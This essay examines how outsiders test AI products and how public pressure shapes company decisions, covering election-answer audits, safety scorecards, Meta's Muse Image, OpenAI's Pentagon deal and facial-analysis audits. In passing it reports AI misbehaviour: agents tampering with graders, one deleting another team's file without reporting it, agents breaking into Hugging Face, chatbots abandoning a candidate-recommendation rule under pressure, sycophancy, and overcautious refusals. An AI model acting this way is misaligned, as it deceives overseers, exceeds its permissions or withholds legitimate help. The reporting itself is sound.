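Before the US elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the consultancy Dewey Digital to test seven AI products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google's search engine. The researchers used Google's autocomplete suggestions as questions, word for word, which makes the questions harder to dismiss as unrealistic. By late October they had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races, according to *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*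 (Gardner, 2026).

In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote contained a wrong or outdated fact, and 5.9% could have misled someone into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. For example, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

Error rates varied widely around the average. Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. If each product gave the same number of answers, the other four must have averaged about 7%. Voters could have avoided much of the risk by choosing a more accurate product, but few could have known which products were more accurate.

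Gardner's announcement doesn't give the size of the October sample. With 200 answers, the true figure could be between about 9% and 19% because of sampling error alone, and with 2,000 answers, between about 12% and 15%. Comparing products requires even more answers, because each product supplied only a fraction of the total.

Katie McQue's NPR report on the results, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), included replies from companies. It was published on 2 November, the day before the election. Anthropic's spokesman, Michael Aciman, objected that the researchers had run part of the test through the company's developer interface, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The testers replied that they had separately compared Claude's answers from that interface with those from its website and found them similar, according to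 Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026).

Anthropic's objection is serious because a program that uses a developer interface sends its requests directly to the model, without the instructions and filters that a company adds to its own chatbot. In early 2024, the news organisation Proof News tested five models this way on voting questions, and Meta called the analysis "meaningless" because the public would not use that version. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* acknowledged the limitation but pointed out that voters may unknowingly use such models through apps that other businesses build on them.

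Proof News then put some of the same questions to the consumer chatbots. Meta AI and Gemini sent people to official websites or an ordinary search instead of repeating the developer versions' inaccurate answers. Claude and ChatGPT also did better on some questions. The interface can therefore make a big difference, and the 2026 testers' reply would be more convincing if they published their comparison. Anthropic could also have helped settle the matter by running the same questions on its website and releasing the answers.

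Microsoft instead said it had "made improvements to how Copilot responds to election-related questions", and did not contest the findings. The statement gives outsiders little to check because it doesn't specify which answers changed or when. Any improvement also came too late for voters who had already missed a deadline.

NPR also ran its own test with three invented New York voters: a liberal, an independent and a conservative. All five chatbots declined at first to recommend candidates. When the testers said they were in a hurry, most of the chatbots stopped refusing, and after two or three prompts every one except Gemini gave both the liberal and the conservative a list. OpenAI objected that the experiment was designed to elicit a particular response and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT.

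OpenAI is probably right that NPR's conversations were unusual. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that requests for whom or what to vote for appeared in about 0.01% of American conversations in a recent week. The analysis covered 250,000 conversations, which outsiders cannot inspect, so about 25 at most contained such a request. But NPR was testing whether a rule against recommending candidates holds when a user pushes a little, and in four of the five products it did not.

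### How definitions make headlines

Several other groups tested chatbots on elections in 2026, and their headline figures differ widely. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found fault with 29% of answers to general questions in English, including incomplete and unclear answers, but only 12% could mislead a voter in a way that mattered. According to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), 90% of election answers in another study failed for inaccuracy, bias or poor choice of sources, and 36% contained a factual error.

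The 90% and 13.9% figures don't necessarily contradict each other, because the studies mostly asked different questions and counted different faults. For someone deciding whether to rely on a chatbot for voting information, the most useful figure is usually also the smallest, the share of answers that could make them lose their vote.

Testers using different prompts and definitions agree that the errors are real, and their agreement is stronger evidence than any one of their percentages. Schaul and Duncan (2026) used another method in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, for the Washington Post. They asked six chatbots for guides to the ballot at addresses in every US county. In more than 3,000 guides, they found frequent mistakes, including a Missouri Senate race that did not exist.

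A test also needs something to compare the chatbot with. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. It also looked at how search engines handled the same problem, because people would otherwise use those. An error rate of 13.9% on voting questions would be an improvement if an ordinary search misled people 25% of the time, but not if it misled them 5% of the time.

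### Public scorecards

A newspaper test shows how a product behaved on a few particular days, while a standing scorecard repeats the same tests on each new model, so readers can compare companies and follow changes. The security company Gray Swan launched one, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, on 1 December 2026. It has 17 sets of tests, which measure how people could misuse a model, how well its safeguards hold up, and how it behaves as an agent. Gray Swan writes and runs the tests and publishes a report on each model.

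One set of tests measures how often an agent cheats, for example by tampering with the program that grades its work. It tests each model in 25 scenarios across 11 environments and repeats every variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one run, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

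The score is an average over the 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4%. Two models a few points apart may differ in only one scenario. The gap between Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large to come from one scenario.

The Future of Life Institute, a donation-funded nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, grades companies instead of models. In the 2025 editions of its AI Safety Index, outside experts gave letter grades for areas such as risk assessment and governance, based on public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. A company could raise its grade by publishing a better policy or filling in more of the survey. That added openness would be useful, but it wouldn't change the answers the company's chatbot gives.

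Tests of behaviour are harder to satisfy with paperwork alone, but companies can still game them. The simplest way is to train a model on the test questions, which Gray Swan tries to prevent by keeping them private. A company could also train the model on very similar tasks, so that it improves on those but not elsewhere. Or it could make the model refuse almost anything about chemistry. Gray Swan's score for chemical misuse measures how often attacks get past the safeguards, so refusing to help with chemistry homework would not count against the company.

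A company may also use a good result to distract from other problems. Raji and colleagues describe how the facial recognition company Clearview AI advertised perfect accuracy for all demographic groups, based on a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. The claim did not address the legal complaints about how Clearview had collected images of people's faces.

The scorecard's publisher needs scrutiny too. A tester that earns money from the companies it ranks has a reason not to offend them, and a campaigning group may prefer results that support its campaign. Publishers can reduce both problems by naming their funders and letting an independent group rerun a sample of the tests.

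### Access, single outputs and famous victims

Journalists and outside testers cannot answer some questions without a company's help. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two researchers from the nonprofit METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. OpenAI chose which dates the researchers could investigate, and its own investigation and planned repairs were outside their scope. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

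The findings can still be correct under these terms. METR disclosed the terms, said its report noted any other removals by OpenAI that were important to its conclusions, and got more complete records after complaining about gaps. But a company that decides which period outsiders may study can steer them away from its worst decisions, and researchers who hope to be invited back may hesitate to object. A reporter with a leaked document has more freedom, although the leaker also chose what to show.

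Testers without access often rely on striking examples. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts on average. Someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of seeing it at least once, but a screenshot won't show whether the answer is rare or appears every time. Testers should publish the number of attempts along with the worst result.

A well-known victim can distort the response in another way. On the day of his report about Meta's rules, Horwitz also published the story of a man with a cognitive impairment who died while trying to travel to meet a Meta chatbot he believed was real (Hendrix (2025), in *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots*). The rules about children provoked the senators' letters. In Tech Policy Press' *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta’s AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), Robert Mahari of Stanford pointed out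 that the man was an adult and worried that lawmakers would overemphasize age checks, which would not have protected the man.

### Checking the promised fix

Proof News checked whether two AI companies had kept their promises about voting information, a follow-up that reporters often skip. In early 2024, OpenAI had said that ChatGPT would direct certain questions about voting procedures to CanIVote.org, and Anthropic had said that Claude would direct voting questions to TurboVote.org. Proof News asked each chatbot six questions that the companies had already seen. Neither chatbot mentioned the promised website in any of its answers, according to Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*.

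Anthropic blamed "a couple of bugs" for a delay, and OpenAI did not respond. Neither company had given a date for its change, so both could argue that they had not yet broken a promise. Reporters can prevent this by asking when a fix will reach users and testing it that day with the questions they saved. The check took 24 answers, including those from Meta AI and Gemini. A similar check of Copilot would show whether Microsoft's improvement works, though the testers would have to update the questions because the 2026 deadlines have passed.

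## How criticism reaches the people who decide

A reporter's test or a leaked document changes a product only if someone with power over the product hears about it and has a reason to act. At most AI companies that person is the chief executive or a senior manager, who can ignore most complaints but finds it harder to ignore criticism once it harms the company.

### Six routes

| Route | Who must act | Usual speed | Companies it barely touches |
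|---|---|---|---|
| Users leave | Many customers, preferably paying ones, who have a good alternative | Days | Those that earn little from each user, or whose AI comes built into a phone or office software |
| Partners and unions object | An organization whose money, content or members the company needs | Days to weeks | Those that don't depend on such partners |
| Staff protest | Employees who are hard to replace | Days to months | Those that are cutting jobs or restrict internal discussion |
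| Investors worry | Large shareholders, or people deciding whether to put in new money | Weeks to months | Those whose founder controls the votes, or that need no new money |
| Officials open inquiries | A regulator or legislator with power over the company | Days for a letter, often more than a year for a penalty | Those with little business in that country |
| Courts award damages | A person with a provable injury and a lawyer | Years | Those rich enough to treat damages as a running cost |

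These speeds are approximate, and a slow route can have an early effect through a faster one. In March 2026 OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. The courts may take years to decide them, but OpenAI had already listed them among the top risks to its business in a document for investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). OpenAI was raising money at the time, so it had to care what those investors thought. At Meta, by contrast, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, so unhappy shareholders can sell their shares but can't overrule him.

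Officials also buy AI, and as customers they may want fewer safeguards. The US Department of Defense, for example, punished Anthropic in early 2026 for insisting on limits.

### Muse Image

On 7 July 2026 Meta launched Muse Image, an image generator inside its Meta AI assistant. Users could mention any adult's public Instagram account in a request and use its photos as a reference, and Meta did not notify the person in the picture (Axios, *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent*, 2026). A stranger therefore needed only a username to make a picture with someone's face in it (Identity Theft Resource Center, *The Weekly Breach Breakdown*). Anyone who objected had to find a setting and opt out. Some users who looked for the setting on launch day couldn't find it, and opting out did not affect pictures already made (PYMNTS, *Meta Shuts Down AI Image Tool Following Backlash*, 2026).

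Some critics had large audiences. The advocacy group Public Citizen called the feature an "egregious invasion" of privacy, and the actor Hannah Einbinder urged people on Instagram to turn it off. On 9 July SAG-AFTRA, the union for American screen actors, told its members and everyone else on Instagram to opt out. It said that only a clear opt-in would be acceptable (The Straits Times, *Meta scraps AI image feature amid privacy backlash*, 2026). The talent agency CAA also objected (TheWrap, *Meta Removes Muse AI Instagram Feature After Backlash*).

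Meta withdrew the feature on the afternoon of 10 July, about 77 hours after announcing it. The company said in an update to *Introducing Muse Image* (2026) that it had wanted to offer a useful creative tool and give people control over their public content, but had "heard the feedback that this feature missed the mark". SAG-AFTRA called the withdrawal "the responsible thing to do".

Meta didn't name any critics, so outsiders can't tell how much the union mattered compared with ordinary users. Meta also lost little by withdrawing the feature, which was free and three days old. Nobody had built a business on it, and Meta kept the rest of Muse Image. Other companies have withdrawn features even faster without a dispute with Hollywood. Google Earth's new AI feature lasted one day, according to *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026).

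A determined user can still save a stranger's picture and upload it to Muse Image, but Meta no longer makes it easy to use other people's faces. The launch is harder to excuse, because it was clear from Grok six months earlier what people do with an easy way to alter strangers' photos, and Meta could have asked account holders for permission before 7 July.

### OpenAI's Pentagon contract

In February 2026 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted AI companies to accept "all lawful use" of their models. Anthropic insisted on ruling out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the talks collapsed on 27 February. The administration cancelled Anthropic's government contracts and labelled it a "supply-chain risk", a label it had previously given only to foreign companies, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic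 in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026). Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal with the department.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) published part of the agreement's wording, which let the department use the system "for all lawful purposes" but not for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. The word "private" left a gap, because data brokers openly sell records of where people go, what they read online and how they spend money. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the original terms would have allowed analysis of such purchased data.

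Users reacted the next day. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reported that American deletions of the ChatGPT app rose 295% in one day and one-star reviews rose 775%. Anthropic's Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States that same Saturday (Axios, *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*, 2026).

These percentages make the boycott look bigger than it was. A 295% rise means almost four times as many deletions as the day before, so if one user in 1,000 deleted the app on Friday, about four in 1,000 did so that Saturday. The number of Americans using ChatGPT fell 13% that day, but some of that may have been an ordinary weekend dip, since Lee also found that the number was only 2% lower than a week earlier. Worldwide, daily use rose 3% on the Monday. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's.

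The loss of revenue is also easy to overestimate. OpenAI's 2025 contract with the Pentagon, which the new deal expanded, was worth up to $200 million over two years (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). About 417,000 subscribers paying $20 a month would have to leave for a year to cost OpenAI as much as one year of that contract. Free ChatGPT users could leave in much greater numbers before the company's income suffered, though investors would notice the lost growth.

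Nearly 900 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their companies to refuse the uses that Anthropic had refused. Almost 400 of the first 450 or so signatures came from Google, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spent the weekend answering questions on X and defending the deal, but admitted that "the optics don't look good" (Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*). He then asked Emil Michael, the undersecretary in charge of research, to rework the contract. On Monday 2 March OpenAI published two new clauses that prohibit intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from brokers. OpenAI also said that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), could not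 use its services without a new agreement.

The official reason for the amendment was to make the company's principles "as clear as possible". Altman was franker with his staff, telling them that OpenAI shouldn't have rushed out the announcement on Friday and that the deal "just looked opportunistic and sloppy".

The amendment addressed a specific complaint within three days, and naming purchased data improved on the first version. But it was narrow, because the new clauses don't mention autonomous weapons, which critics had also objected to. The original contract prohibits the system from directing such weapons only where law or policy already requires human control. OpenAI argues that its models can't power a fully autonomous weapon because they run only in the cloud. It also says that it runs its own classifiers and has security-cleared staff involved. These safeguards are probably more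 useful than a clause, but the public can't inspect them.

The surveillance clauses also depend on the words "intentionally" and "deliberately". American agencies have long collected information about Americans while targeting foreigners and treated this as lawful, incidental collection. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) quotes several former officials who thought the wording would still allow this. One of them, Brad Carson, doubted that the exclusion of the NSA was in the contract. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, and The Intercept has sued OpenAI over copyright, so neither is neutral, but their main point doesn't depend on trusting them. OpenAI could have settled much of the argument by publishing the full contract, but it declined to.

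Six months later the terms were still in dispute. A freedom-of-information lawsuit produced a version of the contract that called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI told Biddle that this was an early draft and that the company had rejected the phrase. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew that confirmation. OpenAI may well be right, but the episode shows how little outsiders can verify about a promise in an unpublished contract.

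The criticism also left OpenAI's wider plans unchanged. Its robotics leader, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned in the week after the amendment and wrote that surveillance and lethal autonomy "deserved more deliberation than they got" (Michigan Public, *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal*, 2026). In the autumn the company hired Dan Driscoll, who had recently been Secretary of the Army. *OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes the hire as part of a trend towards defence work.

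### Why Google did not change its deal

Google staff had won a similar fight in 2018, when the company was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage under Project Maven. Thousands of employees signed a petition and several resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. But the project continued, with Amazon and Microsoft taking over the drone work, and Google removed the promise from its website in February 2025, almost seven years after making it.

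In spring 2026 Google agreed to "any lawful" use of its Gemini models on classified networks. About 600 employees, later around 1,000, signed a letter against the deal, but Google went ahead. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) gives several reasons why the letter failed to stop the deal. After Maven, Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organizing harder. Layoffs have weakened employees' bargaining position. Google could also point out that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, and it had seen what happened to Anthropic for refusing.

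The number of signatures is evidently a poor guide to the result. Google had far more signatories than OpenAI on the February letter, but OpenAI was the one to reopen its contract. OpenAI faced angry customers as well as staff, and its deal looked especially bad because it came hours after Anthropic's punishment. Public pressure also did not match the seriousness of the problem. Google's deal came two months later and attracted less attention, although legal experts thought its terms were weaker. One expert reads them as even requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that stop the government from doing something lawful.

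### The return of GPT-4o

Users don't always ask for more caution. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and many users were upset. Some had become attached to GPT-4o, which still had a reputation for pleasing people after OpenAI rolled back its most sycophantic version that April. OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers in August (The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026)).

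OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming off GPT-4o, and had preferred its warmth. It used their feedback to give newer models a friendlier style and settings for warmth and enthusiasm. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, because these improvements were ready and only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day.

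That percentage probably understates how many people cared. If only 5% of ChatGPT's users paid and the rest couldn't select GPT-4o, then 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it. On a service with 300 million daily users, 0.1% is 300,000 people. Some of them started building their own replacements, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). They could do this because GPT-4o remained available through OpenAI's developer interface, as OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms.

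There is a good argument for bringing the model back. People had organized their work around it, and its sudden disappearance could distress someone who confided in it every night. Pushing users towards home-made versions might also be worse, since those lack the filters OpenAI builds around ChatGPT.

The people most attached to a flattering chatbot may be the ones it harms most. Their demand shows that they like it, which OpenAI already knew from the trial that misled it in April, but it is weak evidence that the chatbot is good for them. Bringing the model back until a published end date, with a plain warning about its habits, would give people time to adjust without treating the size of the protest as evidence that the product was safe.

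In February OpenAI withdrew the old model for the second time, despite users' distress. By then it had given two weeks' notice, it had newer models with a similar manner, and far fewer people were using the old one. Any of these could explain why this withdrawal lasted.

### ChatGPT's adult mode

In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults, on the principle that the company should "treat adult users like adults". OpenAI planned the launch for December, then moved it to the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the launch again, saying it wanted to work on personalization and that getting the experience right would take more time (The Hans India's *OpenAI Pushes Back ‘Adult Mode’ Rollout*). On 25 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely.

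This time the pressure came largely from people with direct access to management. The Next Web, summarizing the Financial Times, describes objections from three groups. OpenAI's advisers feared that sexual conversations would foster unhealthy attachments, and one warned of a "sexy suicide coach". Some employees couldn't see how the project served the company's mission. Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside".

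The product also had technical problems. Models trained on sexual material sometimes produced illegal scenarios, which were hard to filter out. The age-estimation system was wrong about 10% of the time in internal tests, so it would probably have let some minors through.

OpenAI said it held back the adult mode because it wanted long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. But TechSpot reported that the company also said it was refocusing on other products, the reason it had given for closing its video app Sora that same week. The warnings about age checks and attachment were sound, but it is unclear whether the objections stopped the adult mode or made it easier to drop a project that was already late, difficult and not very profitable.

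By September the mode still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). Adults who wanted it have lost something, and a company that promises to treat them as adults owes them an explanation. But this was the least harmful moment to change course, because no teenager had used the product and no adult relied on it. Consulting the advisers before announcing a date would have been even better.

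### Real, narrow and empty changes

A company that says it "listened to feedback" may have done any of several very different things. A reader can tell them apart by comparing what the critics asked for with what the product does afterwards, and by asking whether an outsider could check this.

A real change removes the cause of the complaint for everyone affected. Meta's withdrawal was a real change, at least for the feature people had complained about, and anyone with an Instagram account could confirm it by trying to use someone else's photos. A real change can still be unwise. Restoring GPT-4o gave its users what they had asked for, but it also brought back the model's known fault.

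A narrow change deals with part of the problem, often the part that critics described most precisely. OpenAI's amendment covers purchased data because critics had pointed out that the wording left it out, but the weapons clause is unchanged. A narrow change can be made in good faith, since a company may be able to agree on one clause over a weekend and need months for the rest. It should then say what is unresolved and give a date for returning to it, which OpenAI did not do for the weapons clause.

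Sometimes a company issues a statement but doesn't change the product. Grok stayed the same for several days after its account promised an urgent fix. A statement can also describe protections that exist but don't work. In October 2026 the nonprofit Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens and found that its guardrails did not work as OpenAI had promised (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*). The cause may be poor engineering rather than dishonesty, but that hardly matters to a parent who relied on the announcement.

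Companies can also respond to criticism by removing much more than the harm requires. In February 2024, users of Google's Gemini found that it drew racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War and American founders who weren't white. Google had tuned the model to show a range of people because image generators tend to draw every doctor, for example, as a white man, but the tuning also affected requests that called for historical accuracy. After days of ridicule and political criticism, Google stopped Gemini from making any images of people. It began restoring the feature in late August, first for paying users.

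A short pause was reasonable while engineers looked for the cause. But for six months a teacher couldn't generate a picture of a nurse or a family at dinner because the model had got historical soldiers wrong. Google could have blocked only historical scenes, although a filter for those would also have made mistakes. Overcorrection gets less attention than other failures because each person loses only a little, and few people will campaign over a small loss.

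Chatbots can overcorrect in smaller ways too. In its January post about GPT-4o, OpenAI acknowledged users' complaints about unnecessary refusals and "overly cautious or preachy responses". Refusals that may have seemed safe to the company left people without answers to questions about medicines or legal problems.

### Slow laws and loud critics

Supporters of public pressure argue that it is often the only check available. Regulators were still investigating Grok's images eleven months after they appeared, while Meta's feature was gone in three days. The law also permits some of the conduct that critics object to. Experts told Nolan that American agencies may buy people's data from brokers and analyse it with AI, despite laws that seem to forbid mass surveillance. A lawsuit against OpenAI for permitting this lawful analysis would probably have failed, but a weekend of criticism led to a contractual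 limit on it, though an uncertain one.

Critics of governing companies through public pressure reply that it rewards whoever makes the most noise. SAG-AFTRA and CAA can get a technology company's attention in a day. A woman whose former partner makes humiliating pictures of her usually can't, and neither can someone in a country where the company has no office or press contact. Public attention also fades, as Google's employees found when their company signed a weaker contract than OpenAI's and people had moved on. Competitors may also benefit from a controversy, which gives them a reason to keep it alive. Claude, for example, gained users from the anger at ChatGPT.

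The objection that public pressure favors influential people is weaker when the resulting change covers everyone. SAG-AFTRA asked Meta to obtain consent from all Instagram users, and Meta removed the feature for everyone, including people who had never heard of the union. If Meta had exempted famous actors and kept the feature for everyone else, the case would have supported the objection. It therefore helps to check who benefits from a concession as well as who demanded it.

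The objection about noise is harder to answer, because loud demands have conflicted. Users wanted a flattering model back, some were impatient with the phased release of GPT-6 Astra, and adults asked for erotica that OpenAI's own advisers feared. The Pentagon, which can hurt a company more than any boycott can, wanted fewer limits. A company that followed the strongest pressure would keep changing how careful it was.

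Public pressure is therefore a good reason for a company to re-examine a decision, but a poor guide to what it should decide instead. Suppose 100,000 people complain that a chatbot has become less friendly, and twelve carers report that it gets children's medicine doses wrong. The larger group will dominate social media and may well cancel more subscriptions, but the company should investigate the doses first. If the carers are right, it should restrict those answers that day. It should then decide about the chatbot's tone.

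## How often public pressure changes what companies do

Meta withdrew part of Muse Image, and OpenAI amended its Pentagon contract, after about three days of criticism. These cases show that public pressure can work, but not how often it does, because reporters have little new to write about when a company ignores its critics. To measure how often it works, researchers would have to follow many companies over time, including some that nobody criticised. The closest study in AI is several years old and covers software that analyses faces.

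### The companies that Gender Shades named

In 2017 Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, maker of Face++, sold software that guessed whether a photo showed a man or a woman. That May, the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested the three products on faces they had balanced by sex and skin type. Every product made the most mistakes with darker-skinned women. On 19 December the researchers sent the companies their paper, Gender Shades, without any company names in it. The New York Times published the companies' names on 9 February 2018.

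Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), adding two companies that Gender Shades had not covered, Amazon and the much smaller Kairos. In the table, the gap is a product's highest error rate for any group minus its lowest, in percentage points.

| Company | Named in Gender Shades | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
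| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Unknown | 6.6% | Unknown | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Unknown | 8.7% | Unknown | 31.4 |

All three named companies had released new versions, IBM 66 days after receiving the paper, Microsoft after 189 days and Megvii after 190. Error rates fell most for darker-skinned women, by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos made no mistakes with lighter-skinned men, but they did about as badly with darker-skinned women as the named companies had the year before.

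This resembles an experiment, but nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too, from a worse start. The Gender Shades researchers also chose which companies to name partly by market share and influence, and large, influential companies might have improved faster anyway. Even if the researchers had chosen at random, the three named companies would have been the three most accurate one time in ten by chance.

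The companies' announcements are better evidence that the audit mattered, since IBM and Microsoft referred to Gender Shades when they released their new versions. Raji and Buolamwini suggest that naming several competitors at once helped, because none of them wanted to fall behind. Microsoft's new version came out one day before Megvii's, which fits that idea but could easily be a coincidence.

This study can't show whether a private letter would have been enough, because every named company got both the letter and the publicity. IBM, the fastest, released its new version nine weeks after receiving the paper and two weeks after the newspaper article.

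IBM also tested its updated software itself and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, whereas Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. IBM had counted only answers to which its software assigned more than 99% confidence, which probably left out many of the difficult faces. To make its software work better for everyone, IBM had also built a facial recognition dataset from photos that people had uploaded to Flickr under open licences. Those people had not agreed to appear in it.

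The largest concessions came later, during the protests for racial equality in June 2020 (Raji and Buolamwini, *Actionable Auditing, Revisited*, 2022). IBM left the facial recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to the police until a federal law regulated the technology. Refusing to sell to the police is a much larger concession than correcting an error rate. By then, civil rights groups and members of Congress had been citing the audit for two years, and some cities had banned the technology. The audit, the protests and the prospect of new laws probably all contributed, but nobody can say how much each did.

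### Fixing only what the auditors tested

In *Saving Face* (2020), Raji, Gebru and colleagues checked whether the improvement extended to tasks other than telling men from women. In October 2019 they tested products from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on 1,600 photos of 80 celebrities. No earlier audit had covered Clarifai. The table gives the accuracy gap, in percentage points, between the groups each product handled best and worst.

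| Company | Man or woman | Smiling or not | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.25 | 8.0 | 29.5 |
| Amazon | 0.5 | 9.8 | 29.1 |
| Clarifai | 19.1 | 3.0 | 11.2 |

Microsoft and Amazon had almost closed the gap on the one task auditors had publicly criticised them for, but a gap of 29 points remained when their products estimated people's ages.

Amazon's result is also a second test of whether naming a company works. Gender Shades had not named Amazon, which had the widest gap in the 2018 test. Raji and Buolamwini named it in January 2019, it released a new version, and by October its gap was half a point. The October test used different photos, of celebrities, who may be easier to classify. But Clarifai had a 19-point gap on the same photos, so they can't have been easy for every product.

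*Saving Face* concludes only that audits "may imply" an incentive to fix the audited task and nothing else. That caution is justified because estimating age is harder than telling men from women, which leaves more room for differences between groups, and no one had measured the age gap before the audits. Clarifai's smaller age gap is not an achievement, because its estimates were within eight years of the true age only 55% of the time.

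If companies mostly fix what critics test, who benefits depends on what critics choose to test. The early audits pushed companies to get better at a task that has no right answer for many non-binary people. Meanwhile, a fault in other facial analysis software was locking transgender Uber drivers out of their accounts. This problem is probably worse with generative AI, which has far more uses than a face classifier. A company can correct the example in the newspaper and miss many similar ones, as X did when it blocked bikinis but not leotards.

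### Forty campaigns to abandon an algorithm

Public pressure rarely comes with a test that can be repeated a year later to see what changed. In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024) studied 40 cases in which people had called on an organisation to abandon an algorithm because of its harms. They selected the cases from three incident databases, research and press reports, and suggestions from activists and other researchers. The algorithms included chatbots, hiring tools, welfare systems and software for predicting crime. The organisations had abandoned the algorithm in 24 of the 40 cases.

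Johnson and colleagues divide such campaigns into six phases, which can repeat or happen in a different order. Tessa, a chatbot run by the US National Eating Disorders Association, is one of their examples.

1. Discovery: people learn that an algorithm exists or does harm. An Instagram user described how Tessa had given her harmful advice.
2. Diagnosis: critics collect more evidence, by testing the algorithm or by requesting documents about it.
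3. Dissemination: the criticism reaches a wider audience. Users' conversations with Tessa went viral.
4. Dialogue: the owner responds. The association's vice president of communications accused the Instagram user of lying, then deleted the comment and retracted it after an outcry.
5. Decision: the owner repairs the algorithm, abandons it or changes nothing, or else a court or legislature decides. The association abandoned Tessa.
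6. Death: the owner deals with what the algorithm has left behind, such as earlier decisions and claims for compensation.

The last phase is often incomplete. Most owners did not revisit the decisions their algorithm had made, and most paid nothing, which is consistent with Xiao and colleagues' finding that compensation is rare. A product that one customer abandons can survive elsewhere. When the Los Angeles police stopped using the crime-prediction software PredPol, its maker still had contracts with dozens of other American cities. A month later, the company changed its name to Geolitica.

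The researchers picked cases for variety and good documentation, and stopped adding them once new cases no longer revealed new kinds of events, so 24 out of 40 does not mean that critics win 60% of the time. They also counted an algorithm as abandoned if it had fallen out of use in at least one place, so PredPol counts as a success for its critics.

Under public pressure, owners dropped consumer products faster than they dropped systems that organisations use to make decisions about people, who may not know that an algorithm is involved. Owners also found it easier to drop a stand-alone product, such as a chatbot, than one that other work depended on. For example, when American courts ruled that algorithms for allocating home care were illegal, officials had to rush to train human assessors.

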